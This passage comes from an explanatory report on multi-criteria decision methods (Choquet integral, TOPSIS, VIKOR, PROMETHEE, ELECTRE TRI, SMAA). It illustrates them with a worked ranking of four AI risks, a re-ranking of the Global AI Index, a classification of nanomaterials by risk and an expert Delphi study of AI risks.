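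Voice-clone fraud (A) scores 20 for irreversibility, 40 for severity and 90 for likelihood. With the synergistic capacity, the calculation is as follows.

- All three criteria reach 20, which contributes 20 × 1 = 20.
- Severity and likelihood both climb another 20 points, which contributes 20 × 0.8 = 16.
- Likelihood alone climbs the last 50 points, which contributes 50 × 0.15 = 7.5.

The total is 43.5. In the weighted sum, the last step would have a weight of 0.4 and contribute 20, for a total of 56.

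A capacity can also represent the director's preferences. Suppose maths and statistics each have a weight of 0.4 and languages has 0.3, while the pairs have weights of 0.6 (maths and statistics), 0.8 (maths and languages) and 0.7 (statistics and languages). Students 1 to 4 then score 11.8, 12.2, 9.1 and 8.9, so student 2 ranks above student 1 and student 3 ranks above student 4.

### The same importance, the opposite order

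With the synergistic capacity, the Choquet integral simplifies to

0.15L + 0.15S + 0.2R + 0.5 min(L, S),

where L is likelihood, S severity and R irreversibility. The redundant capacity gives the same formula with the maximum in place of the minimum.

| Option | Weighted sum | With min(L, S) | With max(L, S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 56 | 43.5 | 68.5 |
| B. Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 54 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
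| C. Mass-casualty weapon | 64 | 41.5 | 86.5 |
| D. Biased hiring system | 52 | 45.75 | 58.25 |

The minimum puts B first and C last, and the maximum reverses that order. Likelihood and severity don't measure the same thing, so a committee would have a different reason for using the maximum here. It might be cautious and want one alarming score to be enough to rank a risk high.

Each criterion's importance is the same in all three columns. Analysts measure it with the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what a criterion adds to a group's weight over every order in which the criteria could join. With the synergistic capacity, likelihood adds 0.15 in the three of six possible orders where it joins before severity and 0.65 in the three where it joins after, so its average is 0.4. The redundant capacity swaps the two figures, so the average is still 0.4. Severity also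 has an importance of 0.4 under both capacities, and irreversibility has 0.2.

Only the interaction index differs between the synergistic and redundant capacities. It subtracts the separate weights of two criteria from their joint weight, and averages the result over the groups of other criteria that might already be present. For likelihood and severity, the index is 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.5 with the synergistic capacity and 0.8 − 0.65 − 0.65 = −0.5 with the redundant one. Both results are the same whether or not irreversibility is already present.

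When only pairs of criteria interact, *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) writes the Choquet integral as a weighted sum, with the Shapley values as weights, minus half of each pair's interaction index times the gap between the pair's two scores. C's likelihood and severity are 90 points apart, so an index of 0.5 takes 22.5 points off its weighted sum of 64. B's are 10 points apart, so it loses 2.5. With these weights, C leads if the index is below 0.25 and B leads if it is higher.

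A report that gave only the importances would therefore omit the number that decides the ranking. The synergistic capacity also contradicts the committee's swing-weight answers. The committee said that raising likelihood alone from 0 to 100 would worry it twice as much as raising irreversibility alone, but this capacity gives likelihood alone 0.15 and irreversibility alone 0.2. Single weights of 0.2 for likelihood, 0.2 for severity and 0.1 for irreversibility would match those answers, with the remaining 0.5 going to the minimum of likelihood and severity. The totals are then 52 for B, 48.5 for D, 48 for A and 37 for C, so the order does not change.

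With the same three weights on single criteria, Keeney and Raiffa's function ranked C first. It spread the remaining 0.5 over every combination of criteria, including severity with irreversibility, and C scores 100 on both. A committee that believes in synergy therefore has to specify which criteria reinforce each other.

The Choquet integral also lets one pair of criteria reinforce each other while another pair overlaps, which Keeney and Raiffa's single constant could not do. Suppose the committee keeps the importances at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the index for likelihood and severity at 0.5, but adds an index of −0.2 for severity and irreversibility. B then scores 52.5, D 47.25, A 45.5 and C 41.5.

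### Re-ranking countries on AI development

A full capacity for *n* criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 free numbers, because the weights of the empty group and the full group are fixed. The version limited to pairs has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − 1 free numbers, which is one importance for each criterion plus one interaction for each pair, minus one because the importances must add up to 1.

| Criteria | Weighted sum | Pairs only | Full capacity |
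|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 27 | 126 |
| 13 | 12 | 90 | 8,190 |

The Slovenian framework for AI readiness has thirteen criteria. Grabisch and Labreuche think the pairwise version is probably the best compromise between simplicity and richness.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024), an early application to AI, used this version with seven criteria to re-rank the 62 countries in the 2023 Global AI Index from the news organisation Tortoise Media. The index is a weighted sum of scores on these criteria: infrastructure, operating environment, talent, development, research, commercial ventures and government strategy. Research has the largest weight, 0.26, and government strategy the smallest, 0.04.

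Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's weights as the Shapley importances and changed only the interactions. They inferred the interactions from the data, reasoning that two highly correlated criteria count the same information twice. All 21 correlations were positive, so every interaction was negative or zero. The highest correlation was 0.86, between research and commercial ventures.

Two methods of turning correlations into interactions produced different rankings. The first made each interaction as close as possible to the negative of its correlation, and its ranking put 29 per cent of all pairs of countries in the opposite order from the original index. The second kept every interaction proportional to its correlation and reversed 21 per cent of pairs. The United States, China and Singapore stayed in the top three places under both methods. The second method changed little else in the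 top ten, where Canada swapped places with South Korea and Israel with Germany, so most of the movement was further down the ranking.

The proportional method produced very weak interactions, all below 0.03 in absolute value. The absolute values of a criterion's interactions cannot add up to more than twice its importance, or a better score on that criterion could lower a country's total. Government strategy has so little weight that this limit also held down the interactions between all the other criteria.

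The weights mattered about as much as the interactions. Moving 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure also made Canada and South Korea swap places. When Campello and colleagues replaced Tortoise's weights with thousands of other possible sets, the resulting rankings differed from the index on roughly 30 per cent of pairs of countries, even with a plain weighted sum.

The larger difficulty is that redundancy in a capacity describes what somebody values, which correlation across countries doesn't show. Countries with strong research tend to have many AI companies, but a government could still value both in full. The director in the student example had a reason to discount statistics when maths was high, but the re-ranking of countries used no such judgement.

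The proportional method can give misleading results when applied to the four AI risks. Likelihood has a strong negative correlation with both severity and irreversibility, which the method would treat as synergy. Severity and irreversibility have a correlation of almost 1, which it would treat as redundancy. With importances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the totals become 54.0 for B, 47.1 for D, 46.2 for C and 46.1 for A. C falls from first place to third even though no one has said that likelihood and severity should reinforce each other. Adding a fifth risk to the table would change the correlations and therefore the totals of the other four.

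Analysts can ask people about interactions instead. *BACQ* (Barbaresco, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes a French project to benchmark quantum computers with a tool from the company Thales that allows for interacting criteria. Users typically say how strongly they prefer one option to another, and the tool can give an interval when their opinions differ.

### The costs of a capacity

Asking people directly for a full capacity is rarely practical. Labreuche and Grabisch (2008) estimate in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* that it would take about 4ⁿ questions, which is 64 for three criteria and more than 16,000 for seven. A committee would also have to judge and compare artificial risks, such as one with the top score for severity and irreversibility but 0 for likelihood. In practice, analysts ask people to compare a few realistic options and then have a computer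 find a capacity that fits the answers.

Often many capacities fit a committee's answers. Suppose the committee accepts importances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, allows interaction only between likelihood and severity, and says it is more worried about B than about C. Any interaction index above 0.25 and up to the maximum of 0.8 is consistent with this. At 0.3 the order is B, C, A, D, and at 0.5 it is B, D, A, C. Reporting only one of these rankings would place C second or last without any basis in the committee's answer.

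The method in *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2019) would show which results hold for every capacity that fits, and how often each result occurs in a random sample of those capacities. Here B always comes first. If every index between 0.25 and 0.8 is equally likely, D comes second in 78 per cent of cases and C in the rest. These results are enough for a committee that has to pick one risk, but not for one that needs the full order.

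The Choquet integral also requires all criteria to share a common scale. With a weighted sum, the committee only has to compare changes in likelihood with changes in severity, but with min(L, S) the committee must say whether a likelihood of 50 is as worrying as a severity of 50. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (Angilella, Corrente and Greco, 2013) gives the example of a car buyer who has to judge whether a top speed of 200 km/h is as valuable as a price of €35,000, which few people could do with confidence.

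The ranking can depend on the answer. If the committee adds 10 points to every likelihood score, the minimum formula gives 58 for B, 48 for C, 47.25 for D and 45 for A, so C moves from last place to second, as it did in the same test of the geometric mean. The Choquet integral is sure to preserve the ranking only when all the scales change in the same way. For example, adding 10 points to every score on every criterion raises each total by exactly 10.

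Labreuche and Grabisch reduce the work of putting criteria on a common scale by fixing two reference levels on each criterion, one completely unacceptable and one perfectly satisfactory. People then have to match only these levels across criteria, and can judge the steps between them one criterion at a time. Many applications skip this work. Timonin (2016) objects in *Choquet integral in decision analysis* that analysts often give categories arbitrary numbers, or treat different measurements as comparable after simple rescaling. He adds that the assumption of a common scale is rarely justified in practice.

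Even a full capacity cannot fit every reasonable set of preferences. In their 2010 survey, Grabisch and Labreuche change the marks in the student example and put them on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 separates good from bad.

| Student | Maths | Statistics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| 7 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| 8 | −1 | 5 | −2 |

For the same reasons as before, the director prefers student 6 to student 5 and student 7 to student 8. The Choquet integral cannot reproduce both preferences. Its weights depend only on the order of an option's scores, and all four students do best in statistics, then maths, then languages. The integral therefore applies the same weights to all four, as a weighted sum would.

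Grabisch and Labreuche respond with a version with separate weights for combinations of good and bad scores. Arcidiacono and colleagues use different capacities at different score levels. Their example is a head teacher who wants strong students to be good at both maths and physics, but is encouraged if a weak student is relatively good at either. A risk committee might similarly want likelihood to matter less once severity passes some level. Each of these extensions requires someone to supply more numbers.

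Arcidiacono and colleagues defend rich models as a way for people to express their preferences in as much detail as they want. The argument is good when a committee can state the interaction itself, for instance that severity should count for little when an event is very unlikely. It is much weaker when the committee has no view and an analyst fills in dozens of interactions from data. Fixing the list of criteria may also be easier than modelling the interactions. If the committee has usable probabilities and losses, for example, it could replace likelihood and severity with expected harm.

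## Distance methods and outranking methods

Most of the rules so far calculate a risk's total from its own scores alone. Distance methods measure how far each risk lies from the best and worst scores in the table. Outranking methods compare risks in pairs and add up the weights of the criteria that favor each one. In both families, a risk's position can depend on which other risks are in the table.

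### TOPSIS

TOPSIS (technique for order preference by similarity to an ideal solution) compares every option with two imaginary ones. In a risk table, the "ideal" is the most worrying combination of scores and the "anti-ideal" the least worrying. The calculation has five steps.

1. Normalise each column by dividing every score by the square root of the sum of the column's squared scores. For likelihood this is √(90² + 50² + 10² + 70²) = 124.9, so 90 for voice-clone fraud (A) becomes 0.721.
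2. Multiply each result by the criterion's weight. A's likelihood becomes 0.288.
3. Take the highest value in each column as the ideal point and the lowest as the anti-ideal. Here the ideal is a risk with scores of 90, 100 and 100, and the anti-ideal is one with 10, 40 and 20.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from each option to both points.
5. Divide the distance to the anti-ideal by the sum of the two distances. This closeness runs from 0 at the anti-ideal to 1 at the ideal.

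| Option | Distance to ideal | Distance to anti-ideal | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Voice-clone fraud | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.529 |
| D. Biased hiring system | 0.215 | 0.194 | 0.473 |
| C. Mass-casualty weapon | 0.256 | 0.228 | 0.471 |
| B. Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | 0.196 | 0.151 | 0.434 |

A ranks first because TOPSIS measures straight-line distance rather than adding the differences. C exceeds the anti-ideal by 0.183 on severity and 0.136 on irreversibility. These sum to 0.319, well above A's lead of 0.256 on likelihood, but the straight-line distance is only 0.228. A committee that chose TOPSIS probably did not intend to discount a risk for scoring high on two criteria instead of one.

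B is the nearest of the four to the ideal but ranks last because it is also the nearest to the anti-ideal. Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, object that TOPSIS combines the two distances without considering their relative importance. They think people reasonably want to be close to the ideal, but that being far from the worst point is a goal only in particular situations.

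Opricovic and Tzeng's main example is a beginner choosing a mountain. She wants low risk and high altitude, and weights them equally. The easiest mountain has a risk rating of 1 and an altitude of 3,000 metres, the middle one 2 and 3,750 metres, and the hardest 5 and 4,500 metres. TOPSIS ranks the easiest first, with a closeness of 0.762 against 0.722 for the middle one. They then number the risk levels from 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, and measure altitude in kilometres above the foothills instead of metres above the sea. With these scales, the middle mountain ranks first with 0.612 and the easiest ranks last with 0.489.

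Moving the zero point of a criterion's scale can change the ranking, because it changes the number that the criterion's column is divided by. In the running example, adding 10 points to every likelihood score puts C ahead of A by 0.504 to 0.496. Changing only the unit, such as from metres to kilometres, has no effect.

### Rank reversal

Suppose the committee hands fraud to the finance department and deletes A from the table. TOPSIS then gives D 0.565, B 0.519 and C 0.435. B now ranks above C, although the committee has learned nothing new about either. Analysts call this rank reversal, a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third.

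The normalisation causes this reversal. Removing A's likelihood score of 90 lowers the divisor for likelihood from 124.9 to 86.6, so each point of likelihood counts for 44 per cent more. The divisors for severity and irreversibility hardly change. As a result, C, the least likely risk, falls behind B. If the analyst leaves the scores on their 0-to-100 scales instead, C stays ahead of B with or without A.

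Adding or removing an extreme option can also cause reversals, because it moves the ideal and anti-ideal points. García-Cascales and Lamata (2012), in *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, propose changes to the algorithm to solve the problem. One way to prevent reversals is to fix the scales and both reference points in advance, such as at 0 and 100 on every criterion, so that each option's closeness depends only on its own scores. The order would then be A, C, B, D whatever other options the table contained.

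Researchers first discussed rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), according to *Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality* (2025). The original AHP scales the options' scores on each criterion to add up to 1, so removing one option changes the scores of all the others. When the running example is rescaled this way, B leads D by 0.239 to 0.231 in the weighted sum. Without A, D leads B by 0.337 to 0.326. In a weighted sum on fixed scales, removing an option cannot change the order of the others.

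### VIKOR

VIKOR, which Opricovic introduced in 1998, measures only the distance from the ideal, but in two ways. The analyst takes each option's gap from the highest score in a column, divides it by the column's range and multiplies it by the weight. The sum of these gaps shows how the option does overall, while the largest single gap stands for the complaint of whoever cares most about that criterion. The method rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the options and combines them as

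Q = v × (total gap) + (1 − v) × (largest gap),

where v is usually 0.5. A low Q means a high rank.

| Option | Total gap | Largest gap | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.592 | 0.267 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.642 | 0.367 | 0.88 |
| A | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.91 |

This is the reverse of the TOPSIS order. B ranks first because it has no large gap on any criterion. If v were above 0.56, C would rank first.

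VIKOR also checks whether the winner's lead in Q is large enough, which with four options means at least 1/3. B leads C by 0.10, so VIKOR proposes B and C together as the compromise. This is useful because it stops a committee from reading much into a small difference.

In a table of concern scores, the largest gap works much like the minimum, because one reassuring feature, such as C's low likelihood, counts heavily against ranking a risk as worrying. If the committee measures safety instead and looks for the risk farthest from the safest point, VIKOR ranks C as the most worrying and B as the least.

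VIKOR ranks the middle mountain first under either set of units, because its scaling cancels any shift in the zero point. But it still takes the ends of each scale from the options in the table, so adding or removing an option can change the order of the others. Opricovic and Tzeng consider this change logical if the ranking is a competition, and note that fixed end points would prevent it. An annual risk register is not really a competition, so its compilers should probably fix the end points.

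### PROMETHEE

Jean-Pierre Brans introduced PROMETHEE, an outranking method, in 1982. A bibliography of work on it had nearly 2,400 entries by September 2020. The analyst converts the difference between two options on one criterion into a degree of preference between 0 and 1, using a curve called a preference function. Brans and his colleagues proposed six shapes for this curve, the simplest of which treats any lead as full preference.

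Another common preference function has two thresholds. A lead up to the indifference threshold *q* gives a preference of 0, a lead of at least the preference threshold *p* gives a preference of 1, and the preference rises linearly in between. With *q* = 10 and *p* = 50, a lead of 30 points gives a preference of 0.5.

The weighted sum of these degrees, π(*a*, *b*), is the overall preference for *a* over *b*. An option's positive flow is the average preference for it over the others, and its negative flow is the average preference for the others over it. PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, the positive flow minus the negative.

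| Option | Net flow, any lead counts in full | Positive flow, *q* = 10, *p* = 50 | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| A | −0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

With strict preference, A loses to every other risk by 0.6 to 0.4, because severity and irreversibility together outweigh likelihood. With the thresholds, A ranks second, because they discount its small deficits on severity against B and D but keep most of its large leads on likelihood. If *q* were 0 and *p* were 100, preference would be proportional to the lead, and the net flows would rank the risks exactly as the weighted sum does. The preference function therefore determines whether the method behaves more like a weighted vote or a weighted sum.

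PROMETHEE I uses the two flows separately and ranks one option above another only if neither flow contradicts this. With the thresholds above, A ranks above B and D. C has both the highest positive flow and the highest negative flow, so it is incomparable with A, B and D. This result is more informative about C than its first place by net flow, because it shows that there are strong reasons both for and against C.

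Net flows can hide much disagreement. *Evaluating the Promethee ii Ranking Quality* proposes an index for this, the share of pairwise preferences that one could remove without changing any net flow. A high value means that many preferences cancel, either within pairs or around longer cycles. For the four risks, the share is 80 per cent with strict preference and 78 per cent with the thresholds. Some cancelling is normal, and random tables with ten criteria never scored below 50 per cent.

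PROMETHEE is also open to rank reversal. With the thresholds, B and D tie. Adding a fifth risk with scores of 30, 60 and 50 puts D ahead, while adding one with 70, 30 and 10 instead puts B ahead. B dominates the first of these and D dominates the second, so each addition puts the risk that dominates it behind its rival. De Smet warns that people could use this to manipulate rankings. Reversals can only happen between options with similar net flows, and Dejaegere and De Smet (2022) derived a stricter bound on how similar the flows must be. On real datasets, their bound considerably reduced the number of pairs that could reverse.

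### ELECTRE

ELECTRE, the method that Roy devised for SEMA, does not give options an overall score. Instead, one option outranks another if it passes two tests. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* describes them for the oldest version, ELECTRE I. The first option passes the concordance test if the criteria on which it scores at least as high as the second have weights that add up to at least a set level *s*. It fails the discordance test if it falls short of the second by more than a veto threshold on any remaining criterion, however many criteria support it.

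Suppose *s* is 0.6. C scores higher than A on severity and irreversibility, which carry 0.6 of the weight, so C outranks A. If the committee then gives likelihood a veto threshold of 70 points, C no longer outranks A, because A is 80 points ahead on likelihood. A can't outrank C either, because it has only 0.4 of the weight in its favour. The two are therefore incomparable, which is different from being tied. A committee could settle a tie by tossing a coin, but it should discuss why the arguments about A and C conflict.

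ELECTRE I produces a shortlist rather than a ranking. No option on the shortlist may outrank another, and every option left off must be outranked by at least one on it. With the veto, the shortlist is A and C. B and D are left off because C outranks them. Both of them outrank A, but A stays on because C does not outrank it.

Later versions add indifference and preference thresholds to the concordance test. A criterion contributes its full weight if the shortfall is no more than *q*, none if it is *p* or more, and part of it in between. With *q* = 10 and *p* = 50 again, A gets a concordance of 0.8 against B, and B gets 0.7 against A. Each outranks the other, so the method treats them as indifferent. A gap of 20 points on severity is no longer enough to rank one above the other, which seems right if the committee could easily have scored the two differently.

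The weights in ELECTRE I act as votes rather than rates of exchange. Their exact values matter only in determining which groups of criteria can pass the concordance test. With *s* at 0.6, any two of the three criteria are enough to pass, but no single one is. Weights of one third each would give the same results, so irreversibility has as much influence as severity despite having half the weight. Bouyssou advises analysts to find the weights by describing pairs of realistic options and asking whether one is at least as good as the other.

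To set a veto threshold, the analyst imagines an option that is better than its rival on every criterion but one, where it is close to the worst possible. If people refuse to call it at least as good as its rival, the analyst narrows the gap on that criterion until they agree, then sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

### Sorting with ELECTRE TRI

ELECTRE TRI assigns options to ordered classes by comparing each option with fixed boundary profiles. For example, the classes might be "keep watching", "fix within a year" and "stop", with the first boundary at a score of 40 on every criterion and the second at 60. Under the cautious version of the rule, a risk goes into a less urgent class only if it is at least as safe as the boundary on criteria that together carry a required share of the weight, called the cutting level, λ.

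With λ at 0.6, A goes into "keep watching", because its scores of 40 for severity and 20 for irreversibility pass the first boundary. B and D go into "fix within a year", and C goes into "stop". A likelihood veto of 45 points would move A up to "fix within a year", because A's likelihood score of 90 exceeds the first boundary by 50.

Since each risk is compared only with the boundaries, adding or removing another risk cannot change its class. But the result can be very sensitive to λ. Without the veto, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.65 moves A from the lowest class to the highest, because 0.6 of the weight is no longer enough to pass either boundary.

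Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) measures this kind of sensitivity. A computer draws the uncertain values at random many times, repeats the sorting for each draw and counts how often each option lands in each class. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.70, A would land in "keep watching" in a third of the draws and in "stop" in the rest, while C would land in "stop" in all of them.

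### Sorting nanomaterials by risk

As with AI, companies were selling nanomaterials, which have structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, in hundreds of products before anyone had good data on the harm they might do. Most tools for rating their hazards implicitly use weighted sums, according to *How decision analysis can further nanoinformatics*. In *Risk-based classification system of nanomaterials*, Tervonen, Linkov and colleagues (2008) instead used SMAA-TRI, which combines ELECTRE TRI with random sampling, to sort five materials into classes from very low to extreme risk. They wanted a first screening for ecological risk that would show which materials needed further study.

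The materials were a fullerene (C60, a ball of carbon atoms), multi-walled carbon nanotubes, cadmium selenide quantum dots, and particles of silver and aluminium. The table gives the measurements, the range allowed for each weight, and the boundary between low and medium risk.

| Criterion | Weight | C60 | Nanotubes | Quantum dots | Silver | Aluminium | Low–medium boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
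| Agglomeration (clumping) | 0.05–0.15 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Reactivity and charge | 0.05–0.15 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 1–2 | 2 |
| Critical functional groups | 0.05–0.15 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Release of contaminants | 0.05–0.15 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bioavailability | 0.02–0.08 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 70 |
| Bioaccumulation | 0.02–0.08 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Toxic potential | 0.30–0.50 | 10 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 10 | 70 |
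| Size in nanometres | 0.05–0.15 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The first four criteria have ordinal ratings from 1 to 5, where 5 is the riskiest. Each of the next three is a judged probability, in per cent, that the material has significant potential for that kind of harm. Smaller particles count as riskier. The sizes came from the literature, and Tervonen and colleagues supplied the other figures from their own expertise.

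For the ordinal ratings, they set the indifference threshold to 0 and the preference threshold to 1, so that only the order of the ratings mattered. For the three probabilities, the indifference threshold varied from 0 to 10 points and the preference threshold from 10 to 20. For size, the thresholds were about 10 and 25. The simulation also varied the measurements, by 10 points for the probabilities and 10 per cent for size, and drew λ from the range 0.65 to 0.85. It used the cautious assignment rule and no vetoes.

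The quantum dots were high risk in a very large share of the samples. C60 was low risk in 49 per cent. Aluminium was very low risk in 34 per cent, low risk in another 34 per cent, and medium risk or worse in the remaining 32 per cent. Tervonen and colleagues consider an assignment reasonably safe above 95 per cent and advise caution below about 80. They conclude that the data were too imprecise for definite decisions but good enough to justify more research into uses for aluminium and C60 than for the quantum dots.

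These percentages show how often the model reached the same answer across the ranges its designers allowed, not the chance that a material is safe. The class boundaries were fixed, and some look generous. On toxic potential, the criterion with the largest weight, the boundary for very low risk is 60, so a material that experts thought more likely than not to be significantly toxic could pass as very low risk on that criterion.

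The model also had no vetoes, so aluminium's worst possible rating for agglomeration lost it only that criterion's votes, and a third of the samples still put it in the safest class. Tervonen and colleagues present vetoes as an attraction of the method and planned to add them, especially for size, once they had more information. The review *Needs and challenges for assessing the environmental impacts of engineered nanomaterials (ENMs)* classes this work as hazard identification, even though the work has "risk" in its name.

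Cinelli, Coles and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness analysis of a green chemistry-based model*, used SMAA-TRI to sort five ways of making silver nanoparticles into classes by how well each followed the principles of green chemistry. The order of the weights came from a survey of experts instead of the researchers' own judgement. In half of the runs, the class boundaries varied as well. They also compared the results with those of an earlier model, which derived "if–then" rules from two experts' assessments.

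Some of the survey's criteria matched several of the model's, so Cinelli and colleagues tried twelve orders of the weights. They did this for five processes, with both fixed and varying boundaries, which gave 120 comparisons. The two models chose the same class in 103 of them, or 86 per cent. The models agreed in 28 of 30 comparisons in the best set of runs, which had fixed boundaries, and in 23 of 30 in the worst, which had varying boundaries. The boundaries that the earlier study had held constant therefore seem to matter. The number of comparisons overstates the strength of the evidence, because there were only five processes, and two of them accounted for 14 of the 17 disagreements. Many of the same researchers had also built both models.

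### What outranking gains and what it costs

Outranking limits how far many small advantages can make up for one large disadvantage. In a later paper on ELECTRE, Figueira and colleagues give an example with four equally weighted criteria, scored from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The first option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher weighted sum, 8.125 to 8.100, but raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the order. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, ELECTRE treats the first three differences as small or negligible. A veto threshold of 3 then prevents the first option from outranking the second, because the first is 3.1 points lower on the last criterion.

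This example also shows the drawback, since a veto threshold of 3.2 would have let the first option through on that criterion. The thresholds move the points at which a small change can alter the result. Counting votes can also discard information that a committee wants to keep. In ELECTRE I without vetoes, C's severity score of 100 helps it no more against B than a score of 61 would.

Ordinal data cause fewer problems for outranking than for a weighted sum. Raising B's severity from 60 to 66 moved it past A in the weighted sum, but it changes nothing in ELECTRE I's concordance test, because the order on severity stays the same. This advantage shrinks once the analyst adds thresholds wider than one step, because these thresholds, like the weighted sum, treat differences between scores as meaningful.

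Critics object that the thresholds are hard to justify, and Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that there are no guidelines for setting them. Defenders reply that the thresholds have no true values. For Bouyssou, they are conventions that help people structure their preferences, so analysts should always test how much the result depends on them. That is a fair answer for an analyst working closely with a committee, but it will be less satisfying to an outsider, such as a company that wants to know why its product was placed in the high-risk class.

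Another response is to infer the numbers from examples. In *Preference disaggregation method for value-based multi-decision sorting problems with a real-world application in nanotechnology*, Kadziński, Martyn and colleagues (2021) consider it rather unrealistic to expect people to state a model's parameters directly. They had experts judge which precautions were needed in some situations involving nanomaterials, then used a computer to find value functions that reproduced those judgements. Similar software infers the weights and cutting level in ELECTRE TRI.

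Outranking can also produce cycles. Suppose three risks rank in the order X, Y, Z on likelihood; Y, Z, X on severity; and Z, X, Y on irreversibility. With the usual weights and *s* at 0.6, X outranks Y, Y outranks Z and Z outranks X. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Figueira and colleagues see it as a weakness only for someone who insists in advance that preferences must be transitive. A committee that has asked for a ranked list has in effect insisted on transitivity, so it needs a further procedure to break the cycle, and the choice of procedure can affect the order.

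They defend rank reversal in a similar way. If removing a third option makes two others swap places, they argue, the comparison between those two was never robust, and the reversal accurately reflects poor data. A weighted sum may give a stable but meaningless order because the scores could not validly be added. This is a good argument for checking whether an order survives the removal of each option in turn, but a weaker one for publishing just one of the possible orders, since readers who see only the final list will not know which pairs are fragile.

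For AI risks, ELECTRE TRI avoids both of these problems and suits an organisation that needs to decide which risks are intolerable. The other ELECTRE methods are better for choosing a shortlist than for allocating a budget. Figueira and colleagues say that ELECTRE is unsuitable when decision-makers need a score for every option, as they do when comparing the benefits of interventions with their costs. They also think the ELECTRE procedures work best with between six and about a dozen criteria, so the procedures are less suited to a table with only three, like the running example.

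## How AI risk rankings change with the rule and the weights

Published rankings of AI risks also depend on rules and weights, even when the researchers only set out to collect expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study held between September and November 2025. The experts saw the group's ratings and comments between rounds, and 214 completed all three rounds.

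### Twenty-four risks and five levels of severity

The experts considered what might happen by September 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, so an unsure expert could spread the points widely. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts.

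The levels covered ten areas of harm, including democratic norms, privacy and the environment. These are the definitions for two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
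| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

Mean severity is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and falls between 1 and 5. The five highest means under business as usual were as follows.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
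|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm whether or not a person misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

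The five risks are practically tied on mean severity. False information would have tied with the top three if the experts had moved 5 percentage points of its probability up one severity level. The probabilities of catastrophe differ much more, and by that measure competitive dynamics drops from joint first to fourth. But the intervals are wide, and even those for the highest and lowest of the five overlap slightly. They also describe only the uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the panel as a whole could be wrong by more than that.

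Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation, disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this count but twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found risks outside their own fields more salient, or may have cared about things the severity scale did not capture.

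The two lists also come from different voters and different rules. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163, and a risk could rank higher just because its specialists were more pessimistic. Everyone answered the question about concern, which avoids this problem. But counting only top-three choices ignores everything below third place, so a risk that every expert ranked fourth would get no votes, even though one that divided the panel could rank high.

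Saeri and colleagues carried out an expert elicitation, not a full multi-criteria analysis. They did not ask anyone for weights, and each expert had to use their own judgement to merge ten kinds of harm into one severity level. They also collected ratings of how vulnerable different industries are to each risk, but did not combine these with severity. An organisation using the list would have to do that itself. The experts gave health care a median vulnerability of 4 out of 5 to overreliance, which ranks twentieth by severity, so a hospital that copied the severity ranking might place one of its more pressing risks too low.

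### Averaging levels that span orders of magnitude

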